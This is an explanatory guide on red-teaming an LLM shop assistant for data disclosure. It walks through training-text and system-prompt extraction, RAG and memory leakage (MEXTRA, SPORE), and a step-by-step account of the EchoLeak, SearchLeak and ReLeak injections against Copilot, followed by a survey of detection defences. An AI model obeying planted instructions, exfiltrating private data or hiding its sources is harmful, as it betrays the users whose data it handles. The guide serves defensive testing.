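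ZAP, a free scanner for web applications, offers a simpler option called *Fuzz AI Files*. These are lists of inputs for fuzzing, which means sending a program many unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. One list contains repetitive requests, which test whether a model starts to output memorised text, and another contains combinations of special characters. The lists suit the training-data test, but they can't be used to check whether one customer can read another's order.

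Judging the replies is often harder than producing the attacks. IMDA describes three kinds of judge:

- A pattern search is cheap and reliable for fixed formats such as email addresses, but it misses anything in an unexpected form.
- A second language model can recognise a paraphrase, though its verdicts depend on its instructions and its ability.
- A person can handle specialised or ambiguous cases, at a cost in time and with biases of their own.

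Vulcan used a model as a judge and had people review specialised terms. The shop's review should start with a pattern search for the canaries, including reversed and encoded versions. A model can then look for paraphrases of the memo, and a person should read everything that either method flags. If another company hosts the judging model, it will receive the shop's test replies, which is another reason to test with invented customers.

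### Telling a leak from an invention

Language models produce plausible text whether or not they have the facts. If a tester asks for a stranger's address, the model may make one up, and the reply will look just like a leak.

In one of OWASP's example tests, the tester asks the model for John's phone number and counts any series of digits in the reply as a hit. This rule is quick to automate, but it would also flag an invented number, the shop's helpline or an order date. It works as a first pass, but someone then has to compare the digits with John's record.

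IMDA defines the disclosure rate as the share of cases in which sensitive data leaks. It defines the compliance rate as the share in which the application tries to comply with the request, even if it fails. Suppose the testers ask for the invented customer's address 200 times. The assistant gives an address in 30 replies, and two of those contain the correct one, 14 Quillfeather Row. The compliance rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the disclosure rate is 2/200, or 1%.

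A report needs both figures, because the 15% alone would overstate the leak and the 1% alone would hide the assistant's willingness to answer such questions, which IMDA treats as a possible sign of higher risk. The 28 false addresses may also help the shop assess its access control. If the lookup refused the request each time and the model then made up an address, the access rule worked, but the model's habit of inventing answers needs attention. The shop would still need to explain the two real addresses.

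Without a canary, testers must compare the model's reply with the source. To check a supposed leak of the system prompt, they need the real prompt from the developers, because a model can write a convincing false one. Asking again is a weaker check, since a model may give the same invented answer twice.

### Tracing each leak to its cause

The testers trace the leaked text, such as an address, back through the logs. If the address was in the model's input, they look for what put it there. The order lookup may have accepted an account number from the model without checking it, or the search may have returned an old ticket that contained the address. If the address was not in the input, the application may have reused an answer it stored for someone else. If the testers planted the address as a canary after training, it can't have come from the model's weights.

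The testers then check this suspicion by sending the same account number directly to the lookup, using the first customer's session. If the record comes back, the fault is in ordinary code, and a better model would not fix it.

IMDA recommends testing the system prompt by ablation, in which testers run the same questions with and without the prompt and compare disclosure rates. If the prompt increases leaks, the developers may need to rewrite it completely. If it reduces them only a little, IMDA suggests adding examples of the data the model should withhold. The shop can test a filter in the same way, by running the attacks with the filter switched off.

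Ablation measures how much an instruction helps, but it can't show whether an instruction is the right remedy. In IMDA's example, an assistant gives an employee a client's home address, then refuses after the developer adds a rule against it to the prompt. That rule may be enough if the employee is entitled to see the address but didn't need it. If the employee isn't entitled to see it, the assistant should never have had access to it. IMDA repeats OWASP's advice not to rely on system prompts as critical controls.

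The two guides also differ in how much of the system they cover. IMDA's is better on measurement, with its separate rates and its check on wrongful refusals, but it excludes caches and stored data, apart from a reminder to check that sessions are isolated and logs protected. OWASP's gives more attention to the boundaries around the model. A tester who followed only IMDA's guide might never query the search index as another customer.

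### Fixing and retesting

After the developers have changed the lookup to take the account number from the login session, the testers repeat the attacks that worked and try variations of them. They also repeat the ordinary questions, since a hasty fix may leave customers unable to see their own orders.

They should use a new canary for this. A developer could make the old test pass by blocking the words "Quillfeather Row", and copies of the old address may remain in logs or stored answers, which would confuse the result.

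OWASP recommends running the test regularly, and at least before deployment. The shop should also run it whenever the model changes, even if the change is made by the company that rents out the model.

Testers can also use the clean-up to check that deletion works. OWASP advises them to confirm that deleting or restricting a document also removes or restricts it in the search index and any cache. After deleting the recall memo, the testers can ask about recalls again as a member of staff. If the assistant still warns of the fictional kettle, users may also be able to retrieve real documents that the shop has withdrawn.

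### What a finding should record

A finding needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce the leak and later check whether the repair worked. The shop's finding might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A customer can obtain another customer's delivery address |
| Attacker | Paying customer, using her own login and the chat window |
| System | Exact model version, temperature (the setting that controls randomness), versions of the system prompt and filters, tools enabled, date |
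| Attempts | Four wordings, each tried ten times in a new session; six leaks in 40 attempts, all from two of the wordings |
| Evidence | Full text of the attempts and replies, with the matching lines of the lookup's log |
| Cause | The lookup accepts an account number written by the model |
| Severity | High: any customer can do it, and every order is within reach |
| Classification | Sensitive information disclosure, LLM02:2025 in the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications |
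| Retest | No leaks in 40 attempts with a new canary; the lookup refuses direct requests |

The test report should state what its attack success rate counts. Six leaks in 40 attempts is a rate of 15%, but two of the four wordings produced a leak, which is a rate of 50%. Both figures are correct, and a supplier who wanted to look safe would quote the lower one.

To judge severity, OWASP suggests asking whether a leak from a document search crosses a trust boundary, whether it affects one document or a shared source, and whether it can set off further actions. For agents, it also suggests asking how much the system does without a human, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it, which is hard once information has been disclosed.

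OWASP weighs the harm of an attack against its likelihood, and tells testers to assume that attackers already know the techniques. It also warns against dismissing a serious result because it is rare. A fraudster could find a leak that occurs in one of 200 attempts by sending 200 messages.

OWASP allows a system to pass despite a successful attack if the attack raises an alert and the response is quick enough to make the risk acceptable. This part of the guidance suits disclosure less well. It is reasonable when a thief needs hours to copy a customer list and staff can stop the copying after the first few names, but it doesn't protect a customer whose address appears in a single reply.

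The report should also list what the team did not test. OWASP counts gaps in coverage as findings. If the testers never tried the route scanned letters take into the ticket system, the shop should see that gap listed alongside the leaks.

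## The injection and extraction attempts that testers simulate

Once the canaries are in place, the shop's testers need attacks to run. Most published attacks fall into four families. Training-text extraction targets passages stored in the model's weights. Hidden-context extraction targets the system prompt and other material around the user's message. Retrieval leakage exposes documents or remembered conversations that the user shouldn't see. Indirect injection makes another person's session leak the data.

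### Training text

A model that has memorised a passage can continue it word for word when given the opening. To test for this, researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

This test suits a model that only continues text, such as GPT-2, the early OpenAI model from which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text in 2021. Chat models are further trained to answer instead. If a tester pasted half of an old support chat into the shop's assistant, it would probably offer to help rather than supply the other half. According to *Extracting books from production language models*, chat models still memorise text, but this test rarely reveals it.

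In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to repeat a single word forever, and some of its replies contained training text. The longest piece was just over 4,000 characters. The request was unrelated to the training text that appeared, so an attacker could not choose whose data to recover.

In August and September 2025, the book researchers tried to recover thirteen specific books from four commercial models. They first gave each model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 versions of the request, with random changes to capital letters, word order and characters, until one worked. If the reply reproduced at least 60% of the missing part of the opening in one unbroken run of words, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without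 supplying any more of the book.

The table shows their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
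| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and with one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, all four models failed at the opening.

A low figure doesn't prove that a model memorised little. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers noticed that it could refuse a request and then comply with an identical one after a delay, so testers who stop at the first refusal may miss a leak.

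The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers had to show from the output alone that a model had memorised a book. A match of a few words could be chance. Their program therefore finds every run of identical words in the output and the real book, joins runs separated by no more than two words, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The share recovered is

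m / |B|

where m is the number of matching words in the surviving passages and |B| is the number of words in the book. For GPT-4.1 and Harry Potter, m was about 3,200, which at 4.0% implies a book of roughly 80,000 words.

This method is designed to undercount. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with its own scene, using the right characters and similar events, and scored zero. As a control, the researchers tested all four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Every model failed at the opening, as expected. Nasr and colleagues had accepted shorter matches, of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words), but only if they appeared verbatim in a large collection of text that ChatGPT had probably trained on.

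The shop's testers have an easier job than an outside attacker because they know which support chats were used in training. An attacker would have to know or correctly guess how a customer's chat began. A famous novel has also probably appeared in training data many times, in full and in quotations, and a complaint about a kettle only once, so the book results are weak evidence of how easily the assistant would reproduce that complaint. The results are also a year old, and all four models have successors, although the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025.

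### Hidden context

The system prompt is already in the model's input, so an attacker only has to get the model to repeat it. The attacker asks for the text in many ways, each time in a new conversation, and compares the replies to decide which is most likely genuine.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how well prompt extraction works. They wrote five requests by hand, such as one asking the model to repeat the conversation so far, and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They then used 853 prompts from three public collections as hidden prompts for 11 models and tried to recover them. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

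A prompt counted as recovered if the attacker's best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. On average across the three collections, the attack recovered 68% of the prompts from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B, and 86% from GPT-4, or 63% from GPT-4 if every sentence had to match exactly. GPT-4 and several of the other models leaked their system prompts even though a marked boundary separated the system prompt from the user's message.

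An attacker can't check an extracted prompt against the original to see whether the model invented it. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for agreement between extraction attempts, since text is less likely to be invented if differently worded requests all produce it. They trained a small model on 16,000 attempts for which they knew the true prompt. It compares each attempt with the others and estimates how much of the true prompt that attempt contains. When the estimate was 90% or higher, the extracted prompt was correct more than 90% of the time for every model they plotted except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%.

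The shop's own testers can read the real prompt, but the method shows how much an outsider could learn with confidence. If a fraudster asks about refunds in twenty unrelated ways and keeps getting the figure of £40, he has good reason to believe it.

A recovered prompt can also reveal which model a company uses. For each of 60 test services, Zhang and colleagues gave the recovered prompt to six candidate models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. This identified the correct model for 71.7% of the services. An attacker who knows the model can practise attacks on a separate copy without the company seeing them.

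The researchers asked commercial chatbots to give their system prompts in another language, such as Japanese, and translated the replies back into English. A filter that looks for the prompt's English wording would miss a Japanese version. Anthropic had published a version of Claude 3's system prompt, so the researchers could check one of these extractions against it.

Later models remain vulnerable. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 leaked its instructions readily, though its replies were slightly less similar to the true prompt than GPT-4's. Short prompts appeared to leak more easily than long ones. *Just Ask* (2026) used coding agents for the attacks and reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models tested.

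That last result is less certain than it sounds. The paper scores its extractions by how well repeated attempts agree, and it has a score comparing different attack methods for only 32 of the 41 models. Attempts might also agree because the model is giving a description of itself that it learned in training, rather than its prompt. This doubt is greatest for open models such as Microsoft's Phi-4, which anyone can run without a system prompt. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, could calibrate their method because they had planted the prompts themselves.

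*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can sometimes also recover a model's hidden reasoning traces almost word for word through its API.

### Retrieved documents and agent memory

In a RAG system, the user's question determines which documents reach the model. An attacker therefore writes part of his message to resemble the documents he wants, so that the search selects them, and uses the rest to ask the model to reproduce what it received. He then changes the first part to try to retrieve different documents. Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the privacy risks of RAG in 2024.

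A tester at the kettle shop might mention a scalded hand, which should bring up injury complaints, and then ask for the related tickets in full. Next she might mention a late wedding present. She should count the different tickets she obtains as well as the questions that succeed, because fifty successful questions could all return the same ticket.

Some assistants also keep a memory of past requests and retrieve similar ones when a new request arrives, which gives an attacker another store to search. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presented MEXTRA, an attack on such systems. According to *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), MEXTRA was the first systematic demonstration that someone with no inside access could extract users' private requests from an agent's memory.

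MEXTRA's prompts have to locate the stored requests and specify a form the agent can output them in. For instance, an agent that fills in a search box may never print a list in a chat window, but the attacker can ask it to put the stored requests into the box.

The MEXTRA experiments used agents that could store every user's history in one shared session. The researchers acknowledge that giving each user a separate memory would limit the attack. A shop that already separates its customers' histories could therefore use MEXTRA to test whether that separation works.

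*Isolated but Exposed* (July 2026) describes SPORE, an attack that gets past such separation. The attacker operates a tool that the agent uses, which for the shop might be a parcel tracker run by another company. When the model writes a request to the tracker, its input also contains the customer's remembered conversations, so a manipulated model can copy parts of them into the request. SPORE uses the agent's persistent memory to keep influencing the model in later sessions.

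SPORE extracted up to 80.0% of the stored records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% with only 20 triggers. Separating customers' memories doesn't prevent this, because each customer's session sends out her own records. The researchers also showed that if users authorise the tool through a common sign-in standard, the attacker can link the stolen records to users' identities. To simulate the attack, the shop's testers would replace the parcel tracker with their own version, place a canary in an earlier conversation and check whether it reaches them.

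A record in the model's input can also appear in its reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (November 2026) tested whether models would reveal protected records about other people, checking both their reasoning and their final answers. In four families of models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

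Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B, a small open model, reduced the share of final answers that leaked from 55% to 42%. But 65% of the replies then leaked in either the answer or the reasoning, so a tester who read only the answers would have recorded an improvement. Results varied widely between models, and the larger of two Gemma 4 models exposed records in only 3% of replies. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

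These leaks do harm only if someone can read the reasoning, for example because the application displays it or writes it to a log that many staff can open. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so testers who search those logs for the original wording would miss the translations.

### Indirect injection and EchoLeak

In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection by using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its system's rules (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025).

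Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, uses "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make data theft possible. The system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. The kettle shop's assistant meets all three if it looks up orders, reads customers' tickets and displays images in its answers.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, has also faced such attempts. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Copilot to Microsoft, and later published it as EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

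The attacker controlled only the text of an email, which could come from any address. Copilot could read the recipient's mailbox, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Teams chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team connected the two:

1. The attacker writes the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentions an AI. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions doesn't flag it.
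2. He makes the email long and gives it many sections on common office topics, such as leave or training for new staff. If the search system indexes the sections separately, questions on many subjects can retrieve one of them.
3. An employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects, and the email enters the model's input alongside the company's own information.
4. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the address of an image.
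5. Copilot's output filter removes links to outside websites, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It may load images only from approved addresses, so the attacker uses a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and will fetch a page from anywhere.
7. The Teams service requests the attacker's address, and the stolen information appears in his server's log.

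The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list the email among its sources. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link. She did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could take only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the documents fetched for her question and the earlier conversation, so the attacker had to wait for her to ask about something worth stealing. Ravia says that questions on various topics retrieved the email, but he gives no success rate.

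Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Security published the attack in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images and the less common kind of link from outside content, and organisations can reportedly stop it from using external messages in some contexts. Microsoft said no customers were affected and it had no evidence of exploitation. It was well placed to check, since any stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service.

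Ravia argues that defenders should look for an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an outsider makes the model use trusted data that the outsider has no right to. For example, an email that asks for a summary of itself is harmless, but one that asks for the most sensitive item in another document is a violation. The idea resembles the confused deputy, a long-standing concept in computer security that David C applies to language models. Testers can use it to write injections, varying the wording freely as long as the planted text requests data outside itself. Ravia's team sells protection based on this idea, so he is not neutral about existing defences.

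His claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind depends on the word "zero-click". Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. One of them affected Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

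### The same assistant in 2026

Attacks on Copilot continued after the routes used in EchoLeak were closed. SearchLeak, one of the 2026 cases, was a flaw that let attackers steal emails through specially built links. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the victim clicked a link whose address contained instructions for Copilot, which then searched her data. While the answer was still arriving, a timing flaw let the browser load an image whose address contained the results. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, relayed the image request to the attacker.

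On 3 December, Simonovich published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (2026). He and Ravia work in the same research team, which now belongs to the security company Cato Networks. As in EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email and wait for the user to ask Copilot something, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

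The Russian news report *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* ("Your work AI silently forwards secrets", Pravda.ru) describes how the data left in each of the three attacks. In one, the browser loaded an image through Bing. In another, Copilot saved a file with a link containing the stolen data, and Microsoft's background processes followed the link within one to eight minutes, even though the user never opened the file. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to the attacker's server, although according to Microsoft's documentation, the environment for running such code blocked outgoing traffic.

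| Attack on Copilot | What the user had to do | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 flaw in *Trust No AI* | Click a link in Copilot's answer | The link's address | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | An image address, relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a prepared link | An image address, relayed by Bing | 2026 |
| ReLeak | Ask Copilot a question | An image address relayed by Bing, a saved file, or code | September and November 2026 |

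In all these cases, an outsider's instructions reached a model that could also read private data. Microsoft closed particular routes, and researchers found others. ReLeak's saved file and code are the most important additions for testers because the data never appears in the answer. The shop's testers will miss both if they only read replies or stop recording traffic when the conversation ends. They should keep watching outgoing requests for at least ten minutes afterwards and test any claim that a component has no internet access.

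Researchers found all of these flaws, and Cato's team knows of no real attack that used ReLeak. OWASP's incident data also contains few injections, although a victim of a zero-click attack would have had little reason to notice it.

### What each attack needs

The families differ in what they demand of an attacker, which helps testers decide whom to imitate.

| Family | What the attacker needs | Data at risk at the shop |
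|---|---|---|
| Training-text extraction | Access to the model, many requests and, for a particular text, its opening words | Support chats used in training |
| Hidden-context extraction | Access to the chat and perhaps a hundred messages | The £40 refund limit, tool descriptions and internal policies |
| Retrieval and memory leakage | A customer's login and a rough idea of what the documents contain, or control of a tool that the assistant calls | Other customers' tickets, staff documents and past conversations |
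| Indirect injection | A place to plant text that the assistant will read, a user whose question retrieves it and a route out | Anything the user's session can bring into the model's input |

Hidden-context extraction is the easiest to attempt, since any visitor to the help page can do it for very little money, but the refund limit it reveals is worth far less than a list of home addresses. Training-text extraction needs the most knowledge in advance and gives the attacker the least choice of victim. A search that ignores permissions is a more urgent problem, because a customer with one cheap purchase could use it to read strangers' complaints.

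Indirect injection is hard to arrange, but unlike the other attacks, it uses the victim's permissions. The model acts in the victim's session, so the order lookup may correctly approve her access to a record that then goes to someone else. What the attacker can obtain depends on whose session it is. A hidden instruction that works in a customer's chat can expose her order history, while the same instruction in a ticket that a support manager asks the assistant to summarise could expose every complaint the manager is allowed to read.

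## The case for cleaning what goes in

A secret that never reaches the model can't appear in its output, and an injected command can't cause a leak if the application removes it before the model reads it. This argument is strong for secrets. The attacks on Copilot moved data out through image addresses, a saved file and a piece of code, and a defender who tries to block such routes has to think of all of them. If the shop removes a card number from a customer's message before the model reads it, it doesn't matter which route an attacker finds. The number also stays out of the model's reasoning and off the servers of the company that rents out the model.

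Stopping an injection early is similarly useful because an assistant may call several tools before it writes its answer, and a check on the answer can come too late.

### Two jobs under one name

"Input sanitisation" covers both removing or disguising sensitive data and detecting or neutralising hostile instructions. These jobs need different tools, since a masking tool will miss an injection that contains no personal details, and an injection detector will let a card number through because it isn't hostile.

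OWASP's guidance doesn't always distinguish between removing sensitive data and blocking harmful prompts. Its 2025 disclosure entry covers both in a single sentence, which advises developers to filter out "potentially harmful or sensitive data inputs". A shop could buy an injection detector, think it had followed this advice, and still send customers' card numbers to the model. The OWASP AI Exchange is clearer because it lists data limits and prompt checks in separate groups of controls.

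For OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection, SC Media reports advice to look for risky keywords, block known patterns and flag attempts to override instructions. OWASP cautions, in a passage quoted in pidsec's *OWASP LLM01:2025*, that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a software company's summary of the new edition, mentions input segmentation, which means keeping untrusted text separate from instructions. Invicti says the injection entry now also covers attacks through images and other media, and attacks that persist in an assistant's memory.

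| OWASP guidance | Removing sensitive data | Dealing with hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 disclosure entry | Mask data before training; tokenise or redact it before the model processes it | Validate inputs strictly |
| 2025 prompt-injection entry | Not its subject | Filter for keywords, patterns and attempts to override instructions |
| AI Exchange | Collect less data, keep it for a shorter time, obscure it in training sets | Validate prompts; separate untrusted text from instructions |
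| 2026 edition, as Superblocks summarises it | Minimise data | Segment inputs |

OWASP evidently doesn't expect input checks alone to be enough. A newer edition of its AI Exchange combines input and output checks in one control, called "prompt injection I/O handling", and has a heading for seven layers of protection against injection.

### Taking the secrets out

Masking replaces a sensitive value with a label, so a card number becomes the words "card number" and the model never receives the digits. Tokenising replaces the value with a stand-in, such as ADDRESS-17, and stores the real value in a separate table. These stand-ins are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads. The model writes its answer using the stand-in, and ordinary code puts the real address back before the customer sees the answer.

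Restoring the real values can undo the protection. If a hidden instruction makes the model write ADDRESS-17 into an image link, code that restores every stand-in will put the customer's real address into the link for the attacker. The code should restore values only in the text on the screen, and only when they belong to the customer who is logged in.

Both methods depend on finding the sensitive data first. OWASP recommends pattern matching, which suits values with a fixed format. Card numbers are especially easy because the last digit is calculated from the others, so code can rule out about nine in ten random numbers of the same length. Names and medical details have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained recogniser, which will miss some and mask some harmless words. A ticket about a scalded hand and a late wedding present might still identify its writer to someone who was at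 the wedding, even if the masking is perfect.

It is often simpler not to send the data at all. The shop's order lookup returns a fraud score, but the assistant can tell a customer where her refund is without it. If the developers delete that field from the lookup's reply, no attack on the model can extract it.

Masking matters most before training because a model's weights, unlike a database, contain no separate row that a developer can delete. The shop should therefore mask last year's support chats before it fine-tunes a model on them. OWASP also recommends teaching users not to enter sensitive information, but customers who want a refund will probably still type their card numbers.

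### Limits, clean characters and pattern rules

The simplest checks for hostile text limit what people can send. WithSecure's *LLM application security canvas*, a consultancy's checklist, suggests limits on length, format, language and character set. These limits work very well for a narrow field, because nobody can write an instruction in a box that accepts only an eight-digit order number. They do much less for a chat window, since a request to repeat the conversation so far fits in one short sentence. A length limit would still have hindered EchoLeak, which depended on a long email.

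Normalising converts different versions of the same text to one form. An attacker can replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, swap letters for digits, or put invisible characters in the middle of a word. A person can still read the word, and the model may too, but a filter searching for the exact spelling won't find it. Developers should send the model the same cleaned text that the filter checked, or the attacker can exploit the difference. They also need to know which languages their customers use, because Persian, for example, uses one of these invisible characters in ordinary spelling.

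Pattern rules then look for known phrases. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) wrote rules to detect attempts to override instructions, extract system prompts, assign the model a role or hide text in an encoding. In the main test, the rules caught 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. However, they flagged 22.9% of a separate set of harmless prompts on subjects such as security and system prompts.

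This supports David C's wariness of phrase lists more than OWASP's advice to use them. Pattern rules take little effort to add and may stop someone who has copied an old attack from the internet, but they are a poor reason to give the assistant access to more data.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new input a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more messages from honest customers.

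False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them hostile, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag nine attacks and about 100 honest messages, so more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks will be honest. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore tests detectors at fixed, low false-alarm rates.

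Some published results look good enough for this, such as the 98.49% accuracy and 0.5% false-alarm rate on 465 records that *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites for a detector called PromptSentinel-X. But that rate amounts to at most about two records, and the training and test data came from matching distributions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* presents a competing product, so it has an interest in criticising PromptSentinel-X, but Shire and Kim found the same problem with a detector they trained themselves.

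They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on about 27,000 prompts. On new prompts from the same sources, it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. They then tried 1,472 harmless prompts that resembled attacks or discussed related subjects. They wrote 600 of these and took the rest from public collections. The table compares this detector with their pattern rules and with four ready-made models at their default settings.

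| Detector | Attacks caught in the main test | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| DeBERTa, trained by Shire and Kim | 96–100%, depending on the type of attack | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |

The table does not rank the detectors fairly, because only the second had trained on data like the test's. The false-alarm rates also do not predict the rates at a kettle shop, where few customers discuss system prompts. But customers do write harmless messages that look like attacks, such as "Please ignore my last message".

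Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, but none gave both good overall accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the harmless prompts from public collections. DeBERTa gave about a third of all the suspicious-looking prompts a score of at least 0.9, so these were confident mistakes. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated the false alarms on the prompts the researchers had written, but most of those on the public prompts remained. They didn't test whether examples closer to the public prompts would have helped. A shop training its own classifier should probably start with its customers' messages.

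Results for the same detector also vary greatly between test sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested what appears to be the same ProtectAI model and found that it caught only 8% of indirect injections, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

A general-purpose language model can act as the judge instead, but its results depend on how the developer words the question. Across the four wordings tested in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. The paper's own method looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, it caught 68.2% of indirect injections, compared with 46.0% for the best practical judge.

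Attacks are even harder to detect in long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on synthetic papers for review, CVs and emails. Five detectors flagged either every paper or none. Prompt Guard 2, which missed most attacks in Shire and Kim's test, caught every attack in the papers but also flagged 75% of the harmless papers. The most usable detector was PIShield, which raised no false alarms on papers or CVs but missed 34% of the attacks in papers and 45% of those in CVs.

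When a developer splits a long document into pieces and checks each one, the false alarms add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one piece of a harmless 50-piece document is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

*From Detection to Decision* (October 2026) tested detectors on a mixture of three public datasets, BIPIA, NotInject and TensorTrust. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. Attacks made up 88% of the mixture, unlike in real traffic, but that doesn't directly change the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The paper concludes that none of the detectors it tested was suitable for automatic blocking when false alarms had to be rare.

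Such a weak detector can still be useful as an alarm. Someone trying to extract the system prompt may send dozens of messages. If the detector catches 12.5% of attempts and each is independent, it has about a 93% chance of flagging at least one of 20 (1 − 0.875²⁰). An honest customer who sends 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so staff should look for accounts with several alarms. This works less well against an attacker who practises elsewhere and then sends one email, and someone who adapts to the detector will be caught less often than calculated here.

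### Marking the text and ranking its source

Other defences let the untrusted text through but try to make the model treat it as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. The application can put markers before and after a retrieved document, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the whole document. It then tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Markers at the start and end are the weakest method, because an attacker who knows them can write a false end marker and continue as if he were the developer. Inserting a character between all the words prevents this attack.

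David C says that Microsoft found such marking can make injection harder, and that even putting outside content in XML tags can help. He describes this as reducing the risk. Work by Ye and colleagues suggests why it can't eliminate the risk, since models judged the role of a text partly by its style, whatever tags surrounded it.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. They give it examples with conflicting instructions, such as a request for a summary in the system prompt and a request for a password in a web page, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* judges filters insufficient and lists this "instruction hierarchy" among three promising research approaches. Such training probably helps explain why plain commands in web pages rarely worked on the models Ye and colleagues tested.

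Marking or ranking untrusted text helps less when the attack isn't phrased as a command. A planted ticket might say that, under the shop's new policy, every refund reply includes the full order record. The model may correctly treat this as information and still act on it. The argument that a model can't obey what it never reads doesn't apply to marking or ranking, because the model still reads the attack.

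### Why SQL injection has a remedy

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because the database interprets the command before it handles the customer's text. It first receives the command with an empty slot, for instance for an order number, and works out what to do. It then puts the customer's text in the slot as a value to compare with the order numbers, so the text can't change the command. A language model can't interpret its instructions first in this way, because it processes instructions and data together, as OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* notes.

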